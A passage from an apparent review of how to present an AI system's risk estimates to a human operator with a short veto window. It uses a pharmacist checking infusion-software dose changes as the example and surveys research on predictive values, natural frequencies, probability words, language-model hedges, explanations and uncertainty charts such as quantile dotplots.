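|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 74%; 90% | 47%; 80% | 32%; 58% | 53; 77 | 10.58; 12.15 |
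| Predictive values (alarm, silence) | 54%, 92%; 78%, 97% | 84%; 91% | 18%; 48% | 53; 72 | 10.97; 12.22 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 87%, 69%; 93%, 89% | 38%; 60% | 33%; 55% | 59; 70 | 9.93; 11.38 |

The kind of figure had no significant effect on trust or compliance, but it had a large effect on reliance, which was highest with predictive values. When the weaker detector was silent, it was right 92% of the time, but students who saw hit and correct rejection rates were not shown this figure. Some may have mistaken the 69% for it, which would explain why they looked at the photographs so often.

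Looking so much hardly improved their detection. Accuracy was 84 to 86% in every group with the weaker detector and 90 to 91% with the better one. The looking also hurt their tracking, and their total scores were significantly lower than those of either other group. The groups shown predictive values and overall success had similar totals. The better figures therefore saved attention that operators need for other work, but did not help people find more threats.

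Du and colleagues' ideal rate of reliance is doubtful. They set it equal to the predictive value, so that people should leave a silent detector alone 92% of the time if it is right 92% of the time. But all silent trials looked the same until the student opened the photographs, so students couldn't tell which 8% to check. To score the most points, a student should have checked either all of them or none, depending on how much checking lowered the score. The total scores are better evidence, and they show an advantage for predictive values over hit and correct rejection rates of between 0.65 and 1.04 points out of 15.

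The experiment also differs from a veto display in two ways. The figures stayed the same for 50 trials, so they described the detector's overall performance rather than the risk in each case. Threats appeared in 30% of trials, a base rate that the students had to guess. An AI's wrong actions are usually much rarer, which widens the gap between detection rates and predictive values.

### Natural frequencies

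"9 of 108 flags" uses natural frequencies, which are counts that keep cases in the groups where they occurred. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995 that these counts make predictive values easier to calculate. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) repeats their best-known example. Breast cancer affects 1% of the women at a screening, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Most physicians in earlier studies thought a woman with a positive result had a 70 to 80% chance of cancer. In natural frequencies, 100 of 10,000 women have cancer and 80 of them test positive, as do 950 of the 9,900 others. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive (7.8%) have cancer.

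In an early test on a similar problem, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer found that 16 of 24 physicians answered correctly with natural frequencies, compared with 1 of 24 with probabilities. Later experiments mostly found smaller gains. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 90 effects from 30 papers and confirmed the advantage. According to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018), McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 version put average success at 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities.

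The benefit of natural frequencies varies with the group and the task. With natural frequencies, the share of correct answers rose from 7% to 45% among medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015), and from 19.7% to 38.8% among managers in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (2015). In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* (2023), almost nobody understood the results as percentages and almost 30% understood them as natural frequencies, yet people rated the two versions about equally useful. A hospital that only asked its pharmacists which format helped them could miss a difference of this size.

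Even with natural frequencies, about three quarters of people fail to solve Bayesian problems. Weber and colleagues found that many of them turned the counts back into probabilities and got stuck. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults and found that the wording matters a lot. In the first experiment, 3.4% of participants solved a medical problem when it used probabilities, and 1.0% solved it when it used natural frequencies in the usual wording. When the researchers tied each number more clearly to its group and signalled which numbers to add, 11.2% solved it.

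In their fifth experiment, only 10.0% of participants solved the problem in words, but 86.7% of the same people could complete the bare sum, "12 out of (12 + 799)". Most could do the arithmetic but did not know which numbers to use.

A computer can pick out the numbers and do the sum before the pharmacist looks at the screen. These experiments therefore strongly support displaying the predictive value, but they support writing it as "9 of 108" instead of "8%" much less strongly. Percentages can be better for some questions. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) describes a study of joint events, such as having breast cancer and also testing positive. Percentages led to more accurate answers than natural frequencies in three of the study's five presentations.

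Whiting and colleagues cite two studies in which health professionals spent 25% longer on problems with probabilities. Binder and colleagues timed 111 medical students without a time limit. With text alone, 6% solved a problem given in probabilities and 42% solved one given in natural frequencies. The median time for a correct answer was 9 minutes 59 seconds with probabilities, based on about seven students, and 4 minutes 13 seconds with natural frequencies. The fastest version, a tree diagram with frequencies, took 2 minutes 55 seconds, nearly six times the pharmacist's veto window.

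### Numeracy

Numeracy, the ability to understand and work with numbers, matters most when the reader has to calculate. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave problems to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies, a format meant to make the calculation easier, mainly helped the more numerate students.

Training can make up for some of this. Fenwick and colleagues describe a Korean study in which about 86% of medical students solved such problems after learning either the formula or a frequency tree. In an older study they cite, people who had learned to draw frequency grids or trees kept most of their skill after five weeks. Among those who had learned the formula, scores fell from about 60% correct to about 20% in that time, unless they were rewarded for continuing to practise. A hospital that trains pharmacists to interpret detection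 rates should probably teach them to count cases using grids or trees.

### A percentage or a track record

Numeracy may matter less when the screen shows a probability that has already been calculated. Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, asked 86 crowd-workers to imagine a retirement village where an AI predicts who is at risk of heart disease. For each of four residents, the participants made their own guess, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and rated on a seven-point scale how likely they were to accept the prediction. They then learned how confident the AI was and rated their likelihood of accepting the prediction again.

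One wording gave only a percentage, such as "the AI is 90% confident". The other added a track record: of 200 residents like this one, the AI had correctly predicted that 180 (90%) were at risk. Twenty-nine participants saw only the percentage, 28 saw only the version with the track record, and 29 saw both.

The size of the percentage mattered most. A confidence of 90% raised acceptance by about half a point, and 65% lowered it by a quarter to half a point. The wording made no significant difference, although people who saw both versions were slightly more inclined to accept after the track-record version. Numeracy had no significant effect either, but participants rated their own numeracy, and they rated it fairly high.

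People who saw both wordings chose the track record as the better help in deciding in 90 of 116 answers, and the plain percentage in only 10. But the track record always came second and included the percentage, so they were choosing between the percentage alone and the percentage with more information. Zukerman and Maruf also chose the confidence levels themselves instead of taking them from the model, so their study shows what makes people accept a prediction, but not whether they accept the right ones. Participants also had no deadline.

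### Reference classes and ranges

A track record depends on which past cases it counts. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for designers of patients' decision aids, objects to statements such as "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because they don't specify a reference class, the group that the figure describes. "8% risk" has the same problem, since it could refer to all flagged changes in the hospital or only to flagged morphine changes for children.

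The narrower group is more like the case on the screen, but it contains fewer cases. Among participants who saw only the track-record wording, acceptance rose when the record covered 200 residents and fell when it covered 20. They had good reason to be more cautious about the smaller record. If 180 of 200 predictions were right, the 95% range for the true success rate (Wilson's method) is about 85% to 93%. If 18 of 20 were right, the range is about 70% to 97%.

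For the pharmacist's 9 real flags out of 108, the range is about 4% to 15%. Displaying "8.33%" would suggest far more precision than the hospital's data support. The best single estimate is enough for her to choose between stopping the change and letting it through, because the expected loss of each choice changes linearly with p. But a wide range can show her that the software has data on few similar patients.

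A range can also cover different base rates. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* (2008) suggests that predictive values for a range of starting probabilities may serve doctors best. For this detector, the predictive value would run from 4% on a ward where 0.5% of changes are wrong to 32% on one where 5% are. Such a range is useful in a manual, but a screen on a particular ward should use that ward's base rate, and the hospital should update the figure when the base rate changes.

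### Precision and its limits

A displayed number needs enough digits to distinguish cases that call for different actions. A careful check is worthwhile above a risk of about 1.3%, so the pharmacist should let through a change with a 0.6% risk and check one with a 1.4% risk, but a screen that rounds to whole percentages would show both as 1%. Extra digits are useless at high risks, where she would stop the change anyway. Differences are also easier to see between small risks than between high confidence levels. Confidence levels of 99% and 99.9% look almost the same, although the first means ten times as many errors.

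Frequencies are harder to compare when their denominators differ. It takes some work to see that 9 of 108 is a higher rate than 14 of 260. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) found that percentages gave the most consistent impression of a risk, but also made it seem lowest. The same risk seemed higher as "x out of 100", higher again as "x out of 1000", and highest as "1 in x". A screen that switched between these formats could make equal risks look unequal. It is less certain that this would change what operators do. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues found far stronger evidence that formats change people's perceptions than that they change health behaviour.

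The main argument for numbers is that an operator can compare them directly with a veto threshold, and the hospital can later compare them with what happened. But people can read a number correctly and still misjudge how serious it is. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) reports that patients often see a fracture risk of 20% or more as low or intermediate. A pharmacist could make the same mistake with an 8% risk of a wrong dose, which sounds small but is well above her 5% veto threshold. Showing the threshold beside the risk would help her. But each further figure takes time to read, and according to the COVID-19 study, too many numbers overwhelm people and reduce their understanding. In a thirty-second window, the counts and ranges behind the estimate probably belong on a second screen.

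## Showing risk in words

The pharmacist's screen could describe the risk in words instead of showing "8% risk of error". A probability word such as "unlikely" replaces the number and leaves her to judge how likely that is. A fixed category such as "highly confident" appears whenever the software's estimate falls between two cut-offs. A sentence such as "the weight on file is two years old" gives no probability but identifies something she can check.

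Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). Words feel more natural, and exact figures can look more precise than the evidence allows. But readers disagree widely about what the words mean.

### How readers interpret probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines its probability words in a table. For example, "very likely" means more than 90% and "unlikely" means less than 33%. Budescu describes a 2014 survey that drew almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. In all 25 samples, their estimates were closer to 50% than the authors intended. Only 19% of the estimates for "very likely" fell within the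 panel's range.

People who use probability words at work disagree about their meaning too. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, asked 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets to put percentages on terms that mostly came from an official British list. On that list, "remote chance" means 1% to 5%, but the participants' answers ran from 5% to 65%, with a median of 30%. Their median for "highly unlikely", which should mean a higher probability than "remote chance", was only 10%. They were reading English as a second language, which may explain some of the confusion. But when a term came up twice, they gave the same percentage 84% of the time, so most of them had a fairly stable meaning in mind, even though it differed from person to person.

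The official lists also differ. "Highly unlikely" centres on 15% in the British list and 5% in NATO's. With the harms assumed earlier, a pharmacist in a hurry should stop a change with a 15% risk of error, but quickly check one with a 5% risk.

People differ most in how they interpret negative probability words. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues reported that estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". A veto display that describes the chance of a mistake would mostly need the negative words, because most of the system's actions are right.

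The same paper cites evidence that people read a word differently depending on context, including how severe the consequences would be. "Unlikely" may therefore mean one thing beside a morphine change and another beside a fluid change. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effect was "quite uncertain", although other people had assigned both phrases the same probability. A designer who changed "possibly wrong" to "not quite certain to be right" could therefore shift the pharmacist's response bias without giving her any new information.

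### Printing the range beside the word

Wintle and colleagues tested whether readers understand probability words better when they can see the official definitions. Their 924 participants, more than half of them from Australia, read sentences from American intelligence reports and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writer meant. One group saw only the words, a second could open a table of definitions through a link, a third could hover over a word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in the text itself, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

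| Where the range appeared | Overlap with the official range | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Overlap here means the width two ranges share divided by the whole span they cover. If a person takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

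The link and the pop-up helped little, partly because fewer than half of the people given them ever used them. A pharmacist with thirty seconds would have even less reason to look up a definition. In the IPCC survey, printing the range beside the word raised agreement on "very likely" from 19% to 37%. Wintle and colleagues suggest that agreement stayed low there partly because the panel's ranges overlap. "Likely" means anything above 66%, so it includes everything covered by "very likely".

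Some professionals resist putting numbers next to words. Staff at a Canadian intelligence unit that did this from 2004 to 2011 objected at first but got used to it, according to an account that Wintle and colleagues cite.

These experiments measured how people interpreted a word without asking them to act on it. For a veto, the standard ranges are also too wide near the cut-offs between decisions. The pharmacist's cut-off is about 1.3% for checking a change and about 17% for stopping it. "Remote chance" (1–5%) therefore includes some changes she should let through and some she should check, while "very unlikely" (5–20%) includes some she should check and some she should stop. Budescu recommends printing a narrower range when the evidence allows, such as "likely (65–75%)". That would help her too, but she would then be relying almost entirely on the number rather than the word.

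### Categories and their cut-offs

A fixed category gives many different estimates the same label, so nobody can recover the estimate from the label. Suppose the software's developers label every change with less than a 10% risk of error "highly confident" and every other change "less confident". Two changes with risks of 9.5% and 10.5% then look quite different, although the pharmacist should check both. If she lets "highly confident" changes through, the one at 9.5% has an expected loss of 1.81, compared with 0.55 for a careful check. A change with a risk of 0.2% also gets the "highly confident" label, although it is nearly fifty times less likely to be wrong than the one at 9.5%.

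Most of this loss disappears if the cut-offs are set where her best choice changes, at 1.3% and 17% in this example. Close to 1.3%, letting a change through and checking it are almost equally good choices, so it hardly matters which side of the cut-off a change falls on.

However, the right cut-offs depend on the harm. If a wrong morphine dose does 200 times as much harm as a needless stop, she should start checking at a risk of about 0.12%. With a label that suits ordinary changes, she would let dangerous ones through. She also can't combine a label with evidence of her own. Suppose two changes have risks of 0.1% and 1.2%, and both carry a label that means "let through". For each, she notices something in the chart that multiplies the odds of a mistake by five, which raises the risks to about 0.5% and 5.7%. Only the second change needs a check, but she can't tell from the labels which one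 that is.

The organization that issues a list of probability words usually sets the numerical cut-offs between them. Budescu and his colleagues instead ask readers what numbers each word suggests, and place the cut-off between two neighbouring words where it best fits the answers. Cut-offs derived from American answers agreed with about 40% of estimates from Australian and British readers, compared with 26% for the panel's own cut-offs. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI, matching levels of model confidence to hedging phrases using a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions.

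Matching the cut-offs for risk words to everyday usage makes the words easier to understand, but those cut-offs are unrelated to the harm of a wrong dose. For a veto, it makes more sense for the hospital to set the cut-offs from its own estimates of harm than to accept the developers' defaults.

Training people in the official meanings seems to have a limited effect. Dhami and colleagues cite research in which people found it hard to set their own meanings aside. Weather forecasters learn to link particular phrases with particular numbers, but their readings still vary with context as much as other people's, according to Wintle and colleagues. Feedback on outcomes may work better. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, people learned from feedback to correct for misleading confidence scores. A hospital could give similar feedback by showing staff how often changes with each label turned out to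 be wrong. A label with no everyday meaning, such as "band B", might also be easier to teach, because people would have no earlier meaning to set aside.

People also disagree about what the word "confident" describes. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source it cited. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked its answer, so she would not need to. A pharmacist who thought the same would skip the check that the veto is there for. "Chance of error" is harder to misread in this way.

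### Language models that hedge

A language model can also show uncertainty in its answer with a hedge, a phrase that softens a statement. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group of 114 worked without AI. The other three groups saw answers that the researchers had adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

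The AI never expressed doubt to one group. For another, a random half of its answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". The last group saw impersonal hedges instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Everyone could search the internet, and the AI's answers included links.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
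| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. This is weak evidence that first-person wording works better, because the two hedging groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. People were less willing to use the system with first-person hedges than with impersonal ones. No version of the AI made people more accurate than they were without it, but an improvement was unlikely because the AI was wrong half the time.

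Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. In veto terms, first-person hedges raised the catch rate from 44% to 52% and the false veto rate from 8% to 11%. Impersonal hedges raised the catch rate from 33% to 48% and the false veto rate from 5% to 17%. These figures imply that d′ went from 1.26 to 1.29 with first-person hedges and from 1.18 to 0.91 with impersonal ones. The figures are rough because the analysis was exploratory, but they suggest that hedges made people more willing to reject an answer without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging similarly lowered people's confidence and acceptance without improving their accuracy.

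The hedges were placed at random, so they could not have shown people which answers were wrong. The first-person group was probably more accurate because its members were more cautious in general, since they also caught 44% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 33% for people whose AI never hedged. A model that hedged mostly when it was wrong might do better. But the pharmacist has thirty seconds in all, and people in the study spent about two minutes on each question, and 11 to 23 seconds longer when the answer was hedged.

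The wording also affected why people thought the AI expressed uncertainty. Among those who saw first-person hedges, 21% cited the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting information or a hard question. The perceived reason matters for a veto because a pharmacist can sometimes supply a missing fact.

Newer research shows that the effect of a hedge depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people the opening words of an AI's answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. Participants relied on confidently worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese, and they also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese. The paper cites earlier evidence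 that people rely even more on plain statements than on ones that express confidence. If the infusion software hedged only some of its changes, the pharmacist would probably assume the rest were safe.

Readers who share a language don't assign exact probabilities to such phrases either. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages what range of probabilities an AI meant by each of 80 hedged or confident answers. The average range was 22 points wide in Italian and 29 in Hindi. The true spread may be larger, because the researchers excluded people who gave low figures for confident phrases or high figures for doubtful ones.

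Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to put numbers on 11 expressions of probability. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but tended to give higher figures. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. If a model used "possible" to warn of an even chance of error, people would on average underestimate the risk.

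Hedges and labels may have little effect on how accurate people think an answer is. In an experiment, Warren, Eser and their co-authors showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each. Those who also saw an indication of the chatbot's confidence rated the answer's accuracy at an average of 3.77 out of 5 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Whether the indication was a label, a percentage or a hedge made no significant difference. Participants saw only a screenshot and had nothing to decide, so the effect could be larger in real use.

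### Naming the source of the doubt

"The weight on file is two years old" has an advantage over "94% confident" because it shows a pharmacist what to check. She may already know that a nurse weighed the patient this morning. With only the score, she would have to search the whole chart for a problem.

How much this helps depends on how often the sentence names the real fault. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the time taken to check the named item is equivalent to a loss of 0.02, compared with 0.1 for the whole chart. She catches 95% of mistakes when the sentence names the fault and 20% when the fault is elsewhere, and she still stops 10% of right changes. For a change with a 5% risk of error, following the sentence is better than checking the chart carefully if the sentence names the real fault in at least 69% of wrong changes. About 15% is enough to make it better than a hasty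 check. Such sentences could therefore be most useful when time is short.

Some evidence suggests that people make better decisions about relying on an AI when they see where and why it might fail than when they see a general explanation of its reasoning. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in support of this view.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), explanations had no significant effect on whether people accepted an AI fact-checker's verdicts. The 208 participants assessed its verdicts on eight claims, with up to five minutes for each. They could accept the verdict or ask for more research, and could open the two documents behind it. Participants accepted 32% of the wrong verdicts when they read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, 39% when they read an explanation of the verdict, and 36% when they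 saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage.

Fewer participants opened every document when they read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty (55%) than when they didn't (83%). In a study by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw how uncertain an AI was about individual relations within its answer also clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, although they didn't agree with the AI more often. A pharmacist who reads that a patient's recorded weight is old may likewise check only the weight.

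Neither experiment tested an explanation that was just one short sentence. In one case, the fact-checker used about 135 words to explain its uncertainty about whether windmills repay the energy used to build them. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, that takes 34 seconds, which is longer than the veto window. The eight-word sentence about the patient's weight takes about two seconds.

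A short sentence can still be wrong, and a language model can write a convincing reason unrelated to the actual gap in its information. Readers may not notice. Petridis and colleagues cite evidence that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer whether or not it is right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised people's confidence but made them no more accurate than seeing the AI's answer alone. Models may also leave out information when it matters most. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario is severe or the user sounds anxious.

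The hospital can avoid invented reasons by using an ordinary program instead of a language model. The program can compare the date of the patient's last recorded weight with today's date and show a fixed sentence when the gap is too long. That sentence will be true as long as the dates in the record are right, but it may not matter much. If a third of patients have an old weight on file and few of their doses are wrong, the pharmacist will soon learn to ignore it. She still needs the risk estimate beside it to decide whether the old weight is worth checking.

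Fixed sentences also cover only the gaps someone anticipated. If nobody wrote a check for the patient's age, software built on adults' records will show no warning beside a child's dose.

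## Showing risk with charts and colour

A pharmacist who reads "8% risk of error" has to remember that her veto threshold is 5% and compare the two numbers. If the screen shows the risk as a bar with a line marking the threshold, she only has to see whether the bar passes the line. People can compare positions and lengths like these by eye.

Kay, Kola and colleagues note in *When (ish) is My Bus?* (2016) that opacity conveys quantities less effectively than height, width or area. In *Trusting AI* (2025), Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel had 147 people choose moves in scenes from games such as Pac-Man, with an AI's uncertainty shown by the size, colour saturation or transparency of a mark. Size most affected people's trust in the AI and their confidence in their own decisions. The study recorded whether people changed their decisions, but it doesn't show whether they decided better.

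### Four charts of one dose change

Suppose the infusion software is about to raise a patient's insulin rate. It forecasts the lowest blood sugar over the next two hours, and the change counts as wrong if the level falls below 4 millimoles per litre. The middle of the forecast is 6, with a 10% chance of falling below 4. (These figures are invented too.) Given the harms assumed earlier, the pharmacist should check a change with this risk if she has time.

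An interval bar is a line along the blood-sugar scale that covers a stated share of the likely outcomes. A bar for the middle 95% would run from about 2.9 to 9.1. It shows how widely the result might vary, but she can't read the 10% from it.

An icon array is a grid of small identical pictures, each standing for one case. For a 10% risk of low blood sugar, it could be 100 squares with 10 filled in, so that the operator sees the bad outcomes next to the good ones. Kay and colleagues cite a review in which such arrays made people's judgements of medical risk more accurate. But the array doesn't show how low the blood sugar might go.

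A quantile dotplot, which Kay and colleagues introduced, gives both kinds of information. The software cuts the forecast into 20 equally likely slices, puts a dot in the middle of each slice, and stacks dots that lie close together. Each dot stands for a 5% chance. With a line drawn at 4, the pharmacist counts two dots to its left, a chance of 2 in 20, or 10%. Those dots lie at about 2.9 and 3.8, so she also sees how bad the low outcomes would be.

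People can also start with the risk they will accept and use the same chart to find a time. In Vega's *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, a demonstration of a charting tool, a bus passenger who is willing to miss the bus 2 times in 20 counts two dots from the left to find out when to be at the stop.

The number of dots sets the smallest risk that a dotplot can show. With 20 dots, none appears below the limit until the risk reaches 2.5%, but the pharmacist should start checking at about 1.3%. With 50 dots, the first one appears at a risk of 1%, which is close enough. For the morphine change described earlier, checking is worthwhile from a risk of about 0.12%, so the chart would need more than 400 dots. Nobody could count that many in thirty seconds, so a bar or a number is better for rare but serious errors.

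A trend line shows how the software's confidence has changed over time. If its confidence in this patient's doses has dropped from 98% to 90% since noon, the pharmacist can ask what happened at noon. But on a scale from 0 to 100%, that drop looks small, even though the chance of error has risen fivefold. On a scale that runs only from 99% to 100%, a harmless dip can look severe. Plotting the chance of error, with the threshold marked, avoids most of these problems. The pharmacist should still base her veto on the latest value, because a risk can be acceptable or too high whichever way it is moving.

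### The bus experiments

Kay and colleagues tested dotplots on 541 people, 90% of whom already used the bus-arrival app the researchers had redesigned. Each participant saw forecasts of arrival times in four forms: 20 dots, 100 dots, 50 thin stripes, and a density plot (a smooth curve that is higher where an arrival is more likely). After a short tutorial on each form, they estimated probabilities, such as the chance that a bus would come within ten minutes.

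Estimates were most consistent with 20 dots. When the true probability was 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with either 100 dots or the density plot, and 16 with stripes. Kay and colleagues attribute this to subitizing, the ability to recognize a group of up to about five objects without counting them. The stacks in a 20-dot plot are rarely taller than that. With 100 dots, people probably gave up counting and judged the area.

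The 20-dot plot was also the only chart with which people who felt more confident in an estimate tended to be more accurate, although the link was weak. But participants found it less attractive than the density plot, giving it 43 out of 100 and the density plot 66. Most of those who left comments doubted that they could use any of these charts while walking to a bus stop.

Estimating a probability well doesn't guarantee a good decision. For *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) therefore paid people according to their choices. Each of the 408 participants used one of ten displays to make 40 decisions about when to arrive at a bus stop. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins per minute watching television at home and 14 per minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 per minute at the stop. After each choice,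 they learned whether they had caught the bus.

By the last round, the choices of people with a 50-dot plot were worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average. That was 5 percentage points more than for people who saw only a single predicted time, whose choices were also less consistent. A cumulative curve, which shows the chance of still catching the bus at each moment, did nearly as well. Interval bars and density plots did worse, as did a sentence giving the time by which the bus had only a 15% chance of having come. Sentences based on other probabilities came close to the 20-dot plot. Fernandes and colleagues think a single probability is too rigid, because the risk worth taking depends on how bad it would be to miss the bus.

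Neither paper reports a time limit, but Fernandes and colleagues encouraged people to decide quickly. Sessions averaged ten minutes, or at most fifteen seconds per decision, which would fit within the pharmacist's veto window. However, participants had only one task and practised it dozens of times with immediate feedback.

In a pilot study for *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024), people ranked quantile dotplots as vaguer than density plots, and their comments showed that they didn't know the format. In a second pilot, which included an explanation, people ranked dotplots as more concrete than density plots. A hospital that used dotplots would need to explain them before a pharmacist had to use one in thirty seconds.

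The pharmacist's question is also simpler than the passenger's. A passenger chooses one moment among many and needs to know the chance of missing the bus at each. The pharmacist needs only the share of outcomes past a fixed limit, which the software can calculate. Dots therefore probably offer less advantage over a plain bar for a veto than for catching a bus.

### Charts of an AI's uncertainty

Results from Marusich and colleagues support this. Using the census, credit and student records described earlier, they asked people to classify a person in each of 40 cases, for example as likely to pass or fail a course. In their first experiment, 445 participants worked without AI, with an AI prediction, or with the prediction and a picture of its uncertainty. After each case, participants learned whether they were right.

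Showing people the prediction alone raised their accuracy considerably. Adding the uncertainty raised it further, by roughly a quarter of the first gain judging from the test statistics, though this result was barely significant (p = 0.049). People's confidence also matched their accuracy best when they saw the uncertainty. Response times did not differ significantly between the groups, so the gain apparently didn't come from working more slowly.

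The second experiment, with 600 participants, compared a needle on a dial with a dotplot, and a single probability with a range of probabilities. Marusich and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy or speed for either comparison, although they had expected the range to help and the dotplot to show it best. With 300 people on each side of each comparison and almost identical results, a large difference is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

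Few participants corrected the AI often enough to beat it. In the first experiment, 2 of the 150 people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 7 of the 148 who also saw its uncertainty. People had the same information as the AI, so they had little basis for correcting it. A pharmacist who has just spoken to the nurse has information the AI lacks, and Marusich and colleagues suggest that people and AI may do better together in such cases.

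Coarser displays may be enough for deciding when to rely on a model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance*, tested two ways of showing a model's uncertainty in a task about forecasting college admissions. People were more likely to match their reliance on the model to its uncertainty when the display used ordered levels. Such a display could suit a veto well if its levels correspond to letting a change through, checking it and stopping it.

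### Reading the end of a bar as the start of danger

People tend to treat the ends of an interval bar as boundaries, so the same forecast can look dangerous or safe depending on which interval the bar shows. In the insulin forecast, the risk of falling below the limit of 4 is 10%. A bar for the middle 95% of the forecast runs from 2.9 to 9.1 and looks dangerous because it crosses the limit, while a bar for the middle 50% runs from about 4.9 to 7.1 and looks safe.

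*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) describes earlier research in which people decided whether to cut electricity in high winds to prevent wildfires. They were more cautious when the forecast showed a 95% interval rather than a 50% one, which suggests that they looked at whether the interval crossed the danger line.

A designer can choose the interval so that this habit gives the right answer. A bar that covers the middle share w of the outcomes leaves (1 − w)/2 beyond each end. It therefore just touches the limit when the risk is (1 − w)/2. For the bar to touch the limit at a chosen threshold t, the designer needs

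$$w = 1 - 2t.$$

For a threshold of 5%, that is a 90% interval. The pharmacist can let a change through, check it or stop it, so she needs two bars, a thick one inside a thin one. She should start checking at a 1.3% risk, so the thin bar covers about 97% of outcomes, and stop the change at 17%, so the thick bar covers 66%. She lets the change through if neither bar reaches the limit, checks it if only the thin bar does, and stops it if both do. In the insulin example, the thin bar crosses 4 and the thick one ends at about 4.5, so she should check. Nobody seems to have tested this design on a veto, and it works only if the software's forecasts are well calibrated.

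Bars can also mislead operators, because two that look alike can mean different things. One might show the range of the patient's blood sugar, and another the range of the risk estimate, such as the 4% to 15% calculated earlier for a flagged change. Kay and colleagues point out that even scientific error bars are ambiguous, because they may stand for a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% confidence interval. A veto display should use bars for only one purpose and label the scale.

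### Reading faintness as low risk

Designers often use transparency on maps to show uncertain information. In *Transparent Risks*, Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024) found that using transparency this way can make people take too little action. Their participants imagined living in a cabin near a wildfire. In most rounds, they saw a map that marked the cabin and used coloured bands to show each area's chance of burning, and they decided whether to evacuate. Participants received small payments, set so that evacuating was the best choice when the risk was 40% or more.

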